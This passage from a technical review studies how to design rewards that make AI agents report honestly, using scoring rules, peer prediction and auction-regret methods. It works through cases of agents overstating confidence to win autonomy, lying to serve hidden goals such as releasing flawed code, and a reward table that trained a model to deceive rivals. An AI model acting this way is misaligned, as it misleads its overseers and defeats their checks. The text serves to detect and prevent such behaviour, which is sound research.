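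Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. It worked best when the same model made two different predictions, each with random parts of the network switched off. This was faster and more effective than ordinary training with the incentive to manipulate removed.

### When stated confidence earns autonomy

Some systems let an agent act without human approval if it reports enough confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, model an agent with the expected reward

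$$V=w_C\,S(r,p)+w_A\,q(r)\,R,$$

where $S(r,p)$ is a strictly proper expected score for reporting confidence $r$ in an action that succeeds with probability $p$. The probability of approval is $q(r)$, the task reward is $R$, and the weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of calibration and autonomy.

Their main theorem concerns settings where, on some tasks, the best action's probability of success is below the approval threshold. In these settings, no agent can always choose the best action, report its exact probability of success and receive approval. On such a task, the agent must choose a safer action, overstate its confidence or accept a refusal. This follows almost directly from having a threshold, and holds even for an agent that gains nothing from approval.

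They also calculate when overstatement pays. Under the Brier rule and a sharp threshold $t$, an agent below the threshold gains by reporting $t$ whenever

$$w_A R>w_C(t-p)^2.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.9, $w_C$ is 1 and approval is worth 0.09. An agent with a 0.7 chance of success loses 0.04 in calibration by reporting 0.9, so its misreport gain is 0.05. Every agent with a chance between 0.6 and 0.9 does best by reporting 0.9.

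A designer who knows the weights can allow for this. To approve only actions with at least a 0.6 chance of success, they can set the threshold at 0.9, although many of the reports will be false. This correction works only while approval is worth at most $(1-0.6)^2=0.16$. Above that, even with a threshold of 1, some agents with less than a 0.6 chance of success would gain by claiming certainty. The result also assumes that the task reward is the same across these tasks and that agents don't switch to safer actions.

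The model also makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows its exact chance of success and that the evaluator scores its confidence on every task, including those where the agent was refused approval. In practice, a refused action usually has no outcome to score, so the penalty that limits overstatement may be missing.

The theorem also requires the confidence to be right for each task. An agent that succeeds with probability 0.95 on half its tasks and 0.87 on the rest could always report its average, 0.91, which would pass the usual calibration tests and clear the threshold every time. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that pooling tasks this way avoids the trilemma, but argue that it defeats the purpose of checking each decision.

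Their experiment used 100 tasks and Qwen2.5-7B. They generated up to 32 answers per task, calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave its own words, and selected the answer with the highest payoff. Without a bonus for clearing the threshold, choosing from 32 answers roughly halved the Brier loss compared with taking a single answer. Selecting with a large bonus gave a loss 41 per cent higher than selecting without one. The experiment shows how selecting for such a reward affects the chosen answers, but it doesn't show that a model would learn to overstate its confidence, because a formula made the selection.

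One proposal is to have a separate critic report the confidence, with no reward for approval. The critic must know the agent's chance of success, and the tasks it blocks don't get done. Alternatively, the agent can pass difficult tasks to a trusted delegate. The work then gets done, but the designer must enforce honest reporting because the reward doesn't ensure it.

### Agents that act over many steps

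An agent that carries out a long task both predicts the outcome and produces it, so its report consists of its whole course of action and any forecast it makes. If the reward depended only on accuracy, the agent could forecast failure, stop work and receive a perfect score. Chen and Kash cite a related problem studied by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, in which employees who bet on a product's launch date may also be able to delay the launch.

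Othman and Sandholm's rule still works if the designer can observe success. An agent that honestly reports its probability of success, $p$, expects a reward of $p^2$, so it gains by making success more likely. This is still true if it must forecast before starting work, because for any positive forecast $r$, its expected reward, $2pr-r^2$, rises with $p$.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's results also extend to long tasks if we treat each complete plan, including how to respond to new observations, as a single action. Their model already allows recommendations to depend on evidence that arrives later. If the reward is a positive multiple of the designer's utility, the best plan is also the best report. Adding a reward for accurately predicting details, such as when each step will finish, can favour a worse but more predictable plan.

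Randomising is possible in theory but soon becomes impractical as steps are added. A task with ten steps and two options at each has 1,024 possible sequences. If the designer chose among them at random with equal probability, each score would have to count 1,024 times as much, and the best sequence would rarely be used. Hudson's method scales better, because a search that repeatedly halves the set of plans would need only about ten comparisons. However, its guarantee covers only predictors with no other stake in the outcome, and an agent that also carries out the plan may have one.

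The trilemma covers only one-off decisions. It doesn't address an agent that reports honestly on early tasks to win more freedom later.

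## What do the theorems assume about the agent?

The guarantees described so far assume an idealised agent that has a definite probability for every question and wants only to maximise its expected reward. Some schemes also require it to share a prior with its peers and its evaluator. Economists have studied for decades how people violate such assumptions. A trained model may violate them differently, and a reward that gives the ideal agent no reason to lie may still give the model one.

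### Does a language model have beliefs?

The misreport gain is meaningful only if the agent has a belief it could misreport. Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans keep track of many facts because doing so helps with that. Likewise, a model may keep track of what is true because that helps it predict text.

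They also argue that bets and scoring rules can't reveal a model's beliefs the way they reveal a person's, since a model can't receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. This objection is strong against promising a payment in a prompt, but weaker against training, where the reward changes the model's parameters whether or not the model wants the reward. Even so, when Damani and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence, they showed that its stated confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but did not show that it matched a belief the model already held.

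Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look inside the model. They would call an internal representation belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know.
- *Coherence*: it gives rephrasings of a statement the same value and a negation the opposite value.
- *Uniformity*: one method of reading it works across subjects.
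- *Use*: the model relies on it when deciding what to output.

The evidence they review is mixed and comes from models that are now old. Researchers have read the state of a board game from a model's activations, so the search isn't hopeless. One team trained a probe, a small model that reads another model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. A second team found that the pattern separating true from false could differ between positively and negatively worded statements, even when both were about cities. Some of these failures may come from the probes rather than the models.

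People aren't perfectly coherent either, and a reward test can still work despite some incoherence. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.8 when asked whether a program works and 0.4 when asked whether it fails, which implies 0.6 for working. We have no more reason to treat 0.8 as its belief than 0.6. If the belief is 0.6, reporting 0.8 lowers its expected reward by $0.2^2=0.04$ under the Brier rule. We therefore learn little about this agent if the calculated gain from misreporting is below 0.04, but a gain of 0.3 would still matter.

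An agent may also have a range of probabilities instead of one. Economists model such an agent as judging each report by its lowest expected score over the range. Chambers, Healy and Lambert show in *Dual Scoring* that under a strictly proper rule, this agent reports the probability in its range at which an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest. Under the Brier rule, this is the probability nearest to 0.5. An agent that can only narrow its estimate to between 0.4 and 0.8 therefore reports 0.5, the same as an agent that knows a coin is fair, even though the first agent has no single probability to report.

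Beliefs can also change during training. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to demand consistency while a model's parameters are changing, which is reasonable when deciding whether the model has beliefs at all. These changes matter more when testing a reward. The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained got worse at recognising their own invented evidence. If a reward changes what a model believes as well as what it reports, the model may report its beliefs honestly and still be wrong, and a misreport gain calculated from its new beliefs would not reveal the error.

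### When the agent and the evaluator expect different things

Scoring rules for verified outcomes can reward honesty whatever the agent believes, but peer prediction can't, because it also depends on the forecast that the evaluator attaches to each report.

Return to the two agents who examine a program. One of them saw "no" and thinks its peer will say "yes" with probability 0.6. The scoring model has a different prior, and puts that probability at 0.8 after a report of "yes" and 0.3 after a report of "no". Under the logarithmic rule, the agent's expected scores are

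$$\begin{aligned}
\text{"no" (honest):}&\quad 0.6\ln 0.3+0.4\ln 0.7=-0.865,\\
\text{"yes":}&\quad 0.6\ln 0.8+0.4\ln 0.2=-0.778.
\end{aligned}$$

The agent gains 0.087 by lying, because the forecast attached to "yes" fits its belief better than the one attached to "no". Both sides reasoned correctly but started from different probabilities.

The economist Robert Wilson wrote in 1987 that game theorists analyse trading rules well when the participants really do all know the rules, but also tend to treat one participant's beliefs about another as common knowledge. He expected progress to come from "repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions". Bergemann and Morris (2012) start from this criticism in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. They argue that if the best mechanism on paper is too sensitive to use, the original description of the designer's problem was probably wrong.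 They aim to state the hidden assumptions about common knowledge and then weaken them.

In some standard auction models, an auctioneer can take nearly all of the bidders' profit by exploiting a fixed link between what bidders expect of each other and what the item is worth to them. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that this fails when bidders with the same expectations can value the item differently. Peer prediction relies on a similar link, between what an agent saw and what it expects its peer to say.

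A mechanism does not rely on beliefs if it is ex post incentive compatible, meaning that honesty would still be best for an agent that knew what all the others had observed, provided the others report honestly. *Robust mechanism design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2005) examines when a mechanism that must work for all possible beliefs has to meet this standard. The two requirements are equivalent in a broad class of settings, including those where the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of preferences. They can differ elsewhere, for example in some settings where the payments must balance.

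Peer prediction can meet the ex post standard only trivially. If an agent knew its peer would say "yes", it would choose whichever report earned a higher reward against a "yes", regardless of what it had seen. Honesty could be best after either observation only if both reports earned the same reward, and then the agent would have no incentive to be honest. Every useful peer prediction scheme must therefore assume something about agents' beliefs.

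It can assume less than a common prior, though. If the scoring model's forecasts are 0.8 after "yes" and 0.3 after "no", an agent does best to say "yes" when it thinks the probability of a "yes" from its peer is above about 0.56, and "no" when it thinks the probability is lower. The evaluator only needs to know that the agent's probability is above this threshold when it has seen "yes" and below it when it has seen "no", not the exact values. The agent in the example has a probability of 0.6 after seeing "no", which is slightly too high for honesty to be its best choice. If the scoring model had put the probability after "no" at 0.4 instead of 0.3, the threshold would have been about 0.61 and honesty would have been best.

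### Replacing the common prior with a crowd

Qiu, Carroll and Allen describe the second theorem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* as new. It assumes a large and varied pool of participants and experts instead of a common prior. Each of the $n$ participants and $m$ experts has its own prior, drawn independently from one population. The evaluator averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms, a small change from the scheme described earlier.

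Two constants limit how extreme the priors can be. Under any one prior, learning one participant's answer changes the log probability of another's by at most $I_0$. Any two priors differ by at most $L_0$ in the log probability they give to a participant's answer. Let $|\mathcal{A}|$ be the number of possible answers. If $m$ and $n$ are both at least

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\varepsilon}\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\varepsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right),$$

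then with probability $1-\delta$ the scheme is approximately incentive compatible in equilibrium, with a misreport gain of at most $\varepsilon$. The idea is that an agent might profit from a lie aimed at one expert's quirks, but not from one aimed at the average of thousands.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the constants might be finite for a four-option question if everyone gives each option a probability of at least 1 per cent. If everyone still does so after seeing another participant's answer, each constant is at most $\ln 97$, or about 4.6. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula then requires about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. Even this tolerance is loose, because honest agents in the program example earned only 0.019 on average. The published proof also refers to a term that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. This is usual for the inequality the proof relies on,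 but it doesn't match the stated formula. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2$ throughout the formula raises the requirement to about 100,000 of each.

If the possible answers are all free-text strings of fewer than 1,024 characters, the same constants would require more than seven million participants. The constants would also be larger, because two models can assign very different probabilities to a long passage. These are worst-case figures, so a much smaller pool might be enough in practice. The main training experiment used four copies of one model and a single expert, so this theorem can't explain its success.

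Other experiments give more support to the idea of a crowd. The scores separated honest participants from deceptive ones better as the number of participants grew, and groups of experts tended to do better than their best member. The second benefit depended on giving smaller experts more weight. With badly chosen weights, adding experts could make the scores worse.

The assumption of independent draws from one population is hard to satisfy even with many models, because language models learn from overlapping data and many are fine-tuned versions of a few originals. Ten models may supply little more variety than two. The theorem also assumes that the experts come from the same population as the participants. In the paper's most striking results, however, the experts are a hundredth of the participants' size, and their expectations probably differ systematically from the participants'.

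Adding more experts also doesn't help if the agent's own beliefs are far from the average. Suppose thousands of experts give forecasts that average 0.8 after "yes" and 0.3 after "no". The agent that saw "no" and expects "yes" with probability 0.6 still gains 0.087 by lying, however many experts there are. The proof first assumes that all participants hold the pool's average prior. A later step is meant to remove this assumption by averaging over the other participants, but that doesn't change this agent's beliefs. The guarantee therefore seems secure only for agents whose beliefs are close to the average, which excludes an agent that notices a flaw its peers overlook.

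### Attitudes to risk

A policy that maximises its average reward is risk-neutral by definition, so it treats a certain reward of 0.5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 1. A model might still come to weigh gains and losses in reward unequally. For example, if it expected developers to discard any version that scored below some minimum, it would have more reason to avoid bad scores than to seek good ones.

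Chambers and colleagues show how to weaken the assumption of risk neutrality without giving it up entirely. They consider an agent that values a payment $x$ at $-e^{-\alpha x}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. Multiply a proper rule by a positive number $\gamma$, and let $G$ be the curve of honest expected scores. An agent with belief $p$ then chooses the report $r$ that minimises

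$$\gamma\,G(r)+\frac{1}{\alpha}D(r\,\|\,p),$$

where $D$ is relative entropy, which is zero when $r=p$ and grows as the report moves away from the belief. Under the Brier rule, the first term pulls the report towards one half, where the payment is the same whatever happens. The second pulls it back towards the belief. Making $\gamma$ smaller weakens the first pull.

The table applies this to the Brier rule, for an agent with $\alpha=1$ and a belief of 0.7. The last column shows how much expected reward a risk-neutral agent with the same belief would lose by reporting 0.9.

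| Multiplier $\gamma$ | Best report when $\alpha=1$ | Cost of reporting 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.004 |

They prove that for any proper rule, any upper limit on $\alpha$ and any tolerance, some multiplier keeps every misreport within the tolerance, whatever the agent believes. The designer only needs to know that the agent's risk aversion is within the limit, not its exact level. Shrinking the multiplier weakens the incentive, and a multiplier of zero removes it. The theorem doesn't cover risk-seeking agents.

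Experimental economists often avoid the problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. For example, the agent could win with a probability of 1 minus its Brier loss. With only two possible payments, an agent that maximises expected utility wants the highest chance of the larger one, whether it likes risk or not. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) uses this method. In training, a developer could give a reward of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, though this would make the signal much noisier. Chambers and colleagues point out that such lotteries aren't designed for agents who lack a single probability, so they don't help with the agent that reported 0.5 because it had no better answer.

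### Goals that the reward leaves out

A mechanism designer doesn't know an agent's type but usually knows what kind of information is missing. For example, an auctioneer doesn't know how much a bidder values a painting, but can safely assume that the bidder would rather pay less for it. Pęski and Stewart make a stronger assumption, that the researcher knows exactly how the agent values each action in each situation and is uncertain only about what the agent believes.

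A researcher can pay people to answer some questions about a choice honestly, but not others, without giving them a reason to change the choice. On a test that pays for each correct answer, the researcher can ask people how much they expect to have improved between the first half and the second. The researcher can't ask for the probability that their total score exceeds a cutoff, because any payment that rewarded honesty would give some of them a reason to change their test answers. For a single right-or-wrong answer, the researcher can ask for the probability that it is right. A payment that works in that case is, on average, one half plus half of the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

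That reward ensures an honest answer only if the agent wants nothing from its answer except to be right. Training may have given a model other goals that the reward doesn't describe and the developer doesn't know about. Suppose an agent reviews a program and believes with probability 0.8 that it is flawed. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, it expects 0.64 from answering "flawed" with confidence 0.8, and 0.04 from answering "correct" with confidence 0.2. If answering "correct" would get the program released, and the agent values that at more than 0.6, it will lie and answer "correct" despite the lower reward. The misreport gain is still zero for every belief, because it counts only the reward.

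More generally, an agent that assigns probability $p$ to a flaw gives up an expected $2p-1$ points by calling the program correct. If release is worth 0.3 points to it, it lies whenever $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.65. Multiplying the reward by ten narrows this range to between 0.5 and 0.515. A designer could therefore keep the range small as Chambers and colleagues do, by assuming an upper limit on the value of the competing goal and choosing the multiplier based on that limit.

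Competing goals are harder to deal with than risk aversion, for two reasons. First, the remedies conflict, because risk aversion calls for smaller stakes and competing goals call for larger ones. However, paying in chances of a prize would let the designer raise the stakes without making a risk-averse agent more cautious. Second, the designer has little basis for setting the limit. Experiments can measure how much risk people tolerate, but nobody can state in advance how much a model might value an unknown goal, or whether it values the reward at all once training is over.

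Mechanism design can include unknown goals in the agent's type, as Bergemann, Koh and Morris do when they allow for AI agents with unknown preferences. The designer then has to specify which goals are possible, and may not be able to identify them from the agent's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model's outputs depend on its goals as well as its beliefs, and that more accurate beliefs would help a model whose goal is to deceive as much as one whose goal is to tell the truth. If the agent calls a flawed program correct, it may have missed the flaw or it may have a goal that releasing the program would serve, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

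## How can the largest gain from misreporting be measured?

A designer can examine the reward even though a model's answers may not reveal its beliefs or goals. The largest gain from misreporting is the difference between the highest expected reward for any report and the expected reward for the honest one. For a scoring rule, the designer can calculate this with a line of algebra. A reward model has no simple formula, so the designer has to search for the best misreport by trying many of them. Economists who design auctions have the same problem, and they have measured how well such searches work.

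### Worst cases and averages

We can call a scheme approximately incentive compatible if an agent gains at most $\varepsilon$ by misreporting, but we have to specify what the agent knows and whether the limit applies to every agent or only on average. Lubin (2015), in *Games and Meta-Games*, describes the usual assumptions about what participants know. In an ex post analysis, they know everyone's private information. In an ex interim analysis, they know their own and have only probabilities for everyone else's. In an ex ante analysis, they have only probabilities even for their own. Lubin finds ex post analysis unrealistic in many settings because it assumes too much knowledge, and ex ante analysis unrealistic in most because it assumes too little.

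The strictest definition is based on the worst case. *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (Reusche and Della Penna, 2021) gives a version in which no participant can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by misreporting, whatever they know and whatever the others report.

These definitions can give very different numbers for the same scheme. Suppose two bidders compete for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's value for the painting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An honest bidder gains nothing, because if they win, they pay exactly what the painting is worth to them. If the rival bids honestly, the gains from misreporting are as follows.

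| What the bidder knows | Largest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both values | 1 | 0.167 |
| Only their own value | 0.25 | 0.083 |

A bidder who knows both values can bid just above the rival's value. This gains almost 1 when the painting is worth 1 to the bidder and almost nothing to the rival. A bidder with value $v$ who doesn't know the rival's value does best by bidding $v/2$, which wins with probability $v/2$ and so has an expected gain of $v^2/4$.

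The average gain from misreporting can be small even when the gain on some questions is large. Suppose a reward model gives a lie 0.5 more reward than the truth on one question in 50, and no more on the others. The average gain is only 0.01, but an agent that recognises those questions can gain 0.5 on each by lying. A designer therefore needs to know the largest gain as well as the average.

### Regret in learned auctions

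Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to run auctions of several items. Their design, RegretNet, takes in the bids and puts out each bidder's chance of winning each item and the price to pay. Training raises the seller's revenue while pushing down *regret*, the most a bidder can gain by bidding dishonestly. Let $v_i$ be bidder $i$'s true values, $v_{-i}$ the other bidders' values, and $u_i(v_i;b)$ the bidder's payoff when the bids are $b$. The expected regret is

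$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v_i'} u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\Big].$$

The largest gain from misreporting can be measured as the average gain for a bidder who knows everyone's values. To estimate it, Dütting and colleagues drew many sets of values at random. For each set, they started from a false bid and repeatedly adjusted it in the direction that raised the bidder's payoff. They then recorded the gain for each set and averaged the gains.

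They also proved that regret averaged over enough samples is close to the regret on new ones. The theorem covers only sampling error and assumes that the search has found the best false bid for each sample.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

If a search finds a misreport that gains 0.2, the largest gain is at least 0.2, but a better misreport may exist. Trying every possible report quickly becomes impossible. With ten items and 1,000 possible bids on each, a bidder has $10^{30}$ possible reports.

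*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such searches miss. It measured the regret of RegretNet and two later designs, ALGnet and RegretFormer, using the search settings that came with each design. The table gives the results for three bidders and ten items.

| Auction | RegretNet's search | ALGnet's search | RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
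| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 |
| ALGnet | 0.0048 | 0.0016 | 0.0039 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0106 | 0.1440 | 0.0052 |

ALGnet's search found 28 times as much regret in RegretFormer as RegretFormer's own search did. A longer search often finds more. When You and colleagues increased the number of adjustments from 100 to 2,000 for ALGnet, the regret they found rose 33-fold, from 0.00014 to 0.00467. But RegretNet's search used more starting points and adjustments than ALGnet's and found less than a tenth as much regret in RegretFormer, apparently because ALGnet's search moved in much smaller steps. On RegretNet, ALGnet's search found the least regret. A designer should therefore run several kinds of search and keep the largest gain that any of them finds.

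For small auctions, researchers can calculate the largest gain exactly. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) rebuilt RegretNet from parts that an integer program, a standard tool for exact optimisation, can represent. For a given set of values, the program finds the best false bid and proves that no other does better. In auctions of two items to one or two bidders, a search with 1,000 adjustments found only 53 to 84 per cent of the true gain on average.

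A simpler check can show that a full search has failed. For each item, you calculate the gain from the best false bid on that item while keeping the other bids honest. The largest of these gains can't exceed the true regret, since changing one bid is also a way of misreporting. If the full search finds a smaller gain, it has missed a better misreport. The check takes little computation because the work grows in proportion to the number of items. But it can greatly underestimate the true regret when the best misreport changes several bids at once.

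### When a finite test covers every type

In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019), Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik work out when a designer can test a limited number of misreports and still draw a conclusion about all of them. They mainly study participants who know their own type but not the others'. They don't try to measure the worst case over everyone's types, because samples can miss rare cases.

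Their method starts with $N$ samples of the other participants' types, $\theta_{-i}^{(1)},\dots,\theta_{-i}^{(N)}$. The designer chooses a finite set $\mathcal{G}$ of pairs, each consisting of a true type $\theta$ and a reported type $\hat\theta$. For each pair, the designer averages the gain over the samples, then takes the largest average:

$$\hat\gamma=\max_{(\theta,\hat\theta)\in\mathcal{G}}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[u\big(\theta,\hat\theta,\theta_{-i}^{(j)}\big)-u\big(\theta,\theta,\theta_{-i}^{(j)}\big)\Big].$$

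The simplest choice for $\mathcal{G}$ is an evenly spaced grid, but the best misreport may lie between its points. For example, suppose a bidder values the painting at 1 and the grid has bids at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If four sampled rivals value it at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best misreport gains almost 0.3, while the best bid on the grid gains 0.25. If the rivals' values instead all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, a bid just above 0.85 beats them all and gains almost 0.15. No bid on the grid gains anything in this case, because bids of 0.75 or less always lose and a bidder who bids 1 pays the painting's full value.

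The grid fails in the second case because the payoff jumps whenever a bid passes a rival's value, and the jumps are bunched together. Balcan and colleagues therefore require the payoff to change gradually between jumps, at a rate of at most $L$, and the jumps to be spread out, so that at most $k$ of the $N$ samples have a jump near any given point. Here "near" means within the grid spacing $w$. They also assume that participants' types are independent of each other. The true gain then exceeds $\hat\gamma$ by at most

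$$4Lw+\frac{8k}{N}+2\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}}+2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $n$ is the number of participants. The first two terms allow for misreports between the grid points and the other two for sampling error. The number $d$, called the pseudo-dimension, measures how varied the payoff functions are. The more varied they are, the more easily one of them can look good on the samples by chance.

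Balcan and colleagues prove that $d$ is only 2 for the painting auction, but with two bidders and $\delta=0.05$, the allowance for sampling error alone is still about 0.15 with 10,000 samples and 0.02 with a million. The true largest gain in that auction is 0.25, so the allowance with 10,000 samples is more than half the gain being measured.

They also offer a method that doesn't need a grid. It keeps adding pairs whose gains across the samples differ enough from those of the pairs already chosen, and stops when no such pair is left. The method works for any kind of type, but it may be difficult to check whether any such pairs remain.

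Both methods assume that the designer can calculate payoffs from the auction's rules. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, instead treat the auction as a black box, learning about it only by submitting bids from a finite set and observing the results. They also report how certain their estimate of regret is. A developer who can query a reward model but can't analyse it is in a similar position.

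### Why the guarantees don't extend to text

The auction guarantees rely on bids being numbers. A grid can cover numbers because neighbouring bids usually earn similar payoffs, and the designer knows where the jumps are. Texts have no comparable ordering. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence's spelling but reverses its meaning, and two texts that mean the same can earn different rewards because one sounds more confident. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 tokens.

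The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An agent and a reward model that learned from similar data may share misconceptions, so the agent's beliefs can be related to its evaluator's errors. Balcan and colleagues drop this assumption in their ex ante version, but it averages over the agent's own type and could miss a large gain on a rare kind of question.

The exact method isn't a practical alternative yet. Curry and colleagues tested it on auctions with at most three bidders and three items, and a reward model is a far larger network than the ones in those tests. The $2\varepsilon$ bound for text metrics avoids a search, but it requires a limit on the metric's error for every manipulation.

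A designer can measure the largest gain exactly by restricting what the agent may report. If an agent answers yes or no and states its confidence in whole percentage points, it has only 202 possible reports, and a program can score them all. A program can also score every possible set of marks if the reward first turns a text into marks on a short list of points, as ElicitationGPT does, and depends only on those marks. The remaining uncertainty is whether the language model assigns the marks correctly.

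### A procedure for a reward model

For free text, the auction methods suggest the following procedure.

1. Choose questions on which the agent's belief is known, or plant the belief by stating a fact in the prompt. Plant each possible answer equally often, so that a model that always gives the same answer doesn't pass for an honest one.
2. Write an honest answer, and search for the wording of it that earns the highest reward.
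3. Search equally hard for the dishonest answer that earns the highest reward, using a separate check that it contradicts the belief.
4. Subtract the first reward from the second for each question, and count negative differences as zero.
5. Report the largest and average gains, their uncertainty, and how the results changed as the search grew stronger.

The full procedure is a proposal, but researchers have carried out parts of it separately. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) planted facts by stating them in the prompt, but warned that this doesn't establish that the model holds a distinct belief. In their sycophancy tests, Shapira and colleagues compared the average reward for endorsing a user's mistake with the average reward for correcting it, rather than comparing the highest-reward answer of each kind.

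*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a stronger search, in which a policy is trained by reinforcement learning to attack a reward model. The policy gets the most reward when the target model scores an answer highly, other reward models are uncertain about it, and one of those others gives it a very low score. This search finds poor answers, but they may be honest. To search for lies, a developer could replace the other model's low score with the check in step 3. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes a template for instructing a language model to improve one attribute of an answer and change nothing else. A developer could use a similar instruction to reverse one claim without changing the style, which would separate the reward for the lie from the reward for the writing.

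Searching for a good honest answer matters because better wording alone can raise the reward. If a developer compared the best of 10,000 dishonest answers with a single honest one, much of the difference in reward might come from style.

The single-item check for auctions can also be adapted to text. If an agent's report makes ten claims, a developer could falsify them one at a time, which takes ten tests, instead of trying all 1,023 combinations with at least one false claim. The largest of the ten gains is a lower bound on the largest gain from misreporting, and the false claims that raise the reward most are good starting points for a wider search. However, some false claims raise the reward only in combination, such as a wrong answer supported by an invented source.

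Noise in the reward causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If human raters or a randomly sampled judge set the reward, the highest of many scores is partly luck. If 100 dishonest answers all have a true gain of zero, and each measured gain has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best answer will appear to gain about 0.25. The developer can avoid this by choosing the answer with one set of ratings and measuring its gain with another.

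The number of questions limits what the developer can conclude. If a search finds no gain above 0.2 on any of 300 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the same search would find a gain that large on fewer than about 1 per cent of similar questions. A stronger search might still find gains that this one missed, and the result doesn't cover kinds of question that the developer left out.

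### How large a gain matters

Whether a gain of 0.2 is large depends on how strongly training pursues reward, which the penalty for moving away from the starting policy limits. Write $\beta$ for the weight of this penalty, the inverse of the strength of optimisation that Shapira and colleagues call $\beta$. Dividing their formula for the best policy's probability of a misreport by the same formula for the honest report gives

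$$\text{final odds of misreporting}=\text{starting odds}\times e^{g/\beta},$$

where $g$ is how much more the misreport earns. The table shows how often a policy that starts out misreporting 1 per cent of the time would do so at the optimum, if these were its only two reports.

| Gain | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |
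| 0.5 | 2.7% | 60% | 99.5% |
| 1.0 | 7% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

How often the policy misreports depends on the ratio of the gain to $\beta$, so a developer who reports a gain should also report the penalty. A gain well below $\beta$ hardly changes how often the policy misreports. The misreport becomes as common as the honest report when the gain equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the starting odds against the misreport. For odds of 99 to 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that gain is 0.46. Without any penalty, the best policy would always choose the misreport, however small the gain.

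Because the formula is exponential, a search that underestimates the gain can greatly underestimate the misreporting rate. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a search finds a gain of 0.2, which implies a misreporting rate of 7 per cent. If the search found only 53 per cent of the true gain, as in the worst of Curry and colleagues' tests, the true gain would be about 0.38 and the rate about 30 per cent.

A policy may not adopt the misreport that earns the most reward. If that misreport gains 1 point but starts with odds of one in a billion, its final odds at $\beta=0.1$ are only about 1 in 45,000. A more common misreport with a smaller gain could have a larger effect, so the developer should also estimate how often the starting policy would produce each misreport. The formula describes the optimum, and training may stop well short of it, especially when the policy rarely samples the misreport.

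### A reward table that paid for lying

Jayabahu's experiment shows how much a designer can learn from a small calculation before training. To test probes that read the truth from a model's activations, Jayabahu needed a model that lies to some people and not to others. Each prompt stated a secret value, 0 or 1, and the person asking for it claimed to be an ally or a rival. The reward was as follows.

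| Person asking | Truthful answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | +1 | -1 |
| Rival | -2 | +1.5 |

With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that always tells the truth receives an average reward of -0.50, and one that lies only to rivals receives 1.25, as intended. But a model that lies to everyone still receives 0.25. Jayabahu flagged this positive reward for lying to everyone as a hazard in the reward's design.

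The two gains separate the intended incentive from the accidental one. An agent that can't tell allies from rivals has a misreport gain of 0.75, because lying to everyone earns 0.25 and honesty earns -0.50. If we treat the person's role as information about the evaluator, the evaluator-modelling gain is the additional 1.0 the agent can earn by learning that role.

Jayabahu then tried a corrected table, which gave a reward of 1 for the intended answer and -2 for the other, whoever was asking. Telling everyone the truth and lying to everyone now both earn -0.50, so an agent that can't tell the roles apart gains nothing by lying. The evaluator-modelling gain rises to 1.5, since an agent can earn a positive average reward only by responding to the role.

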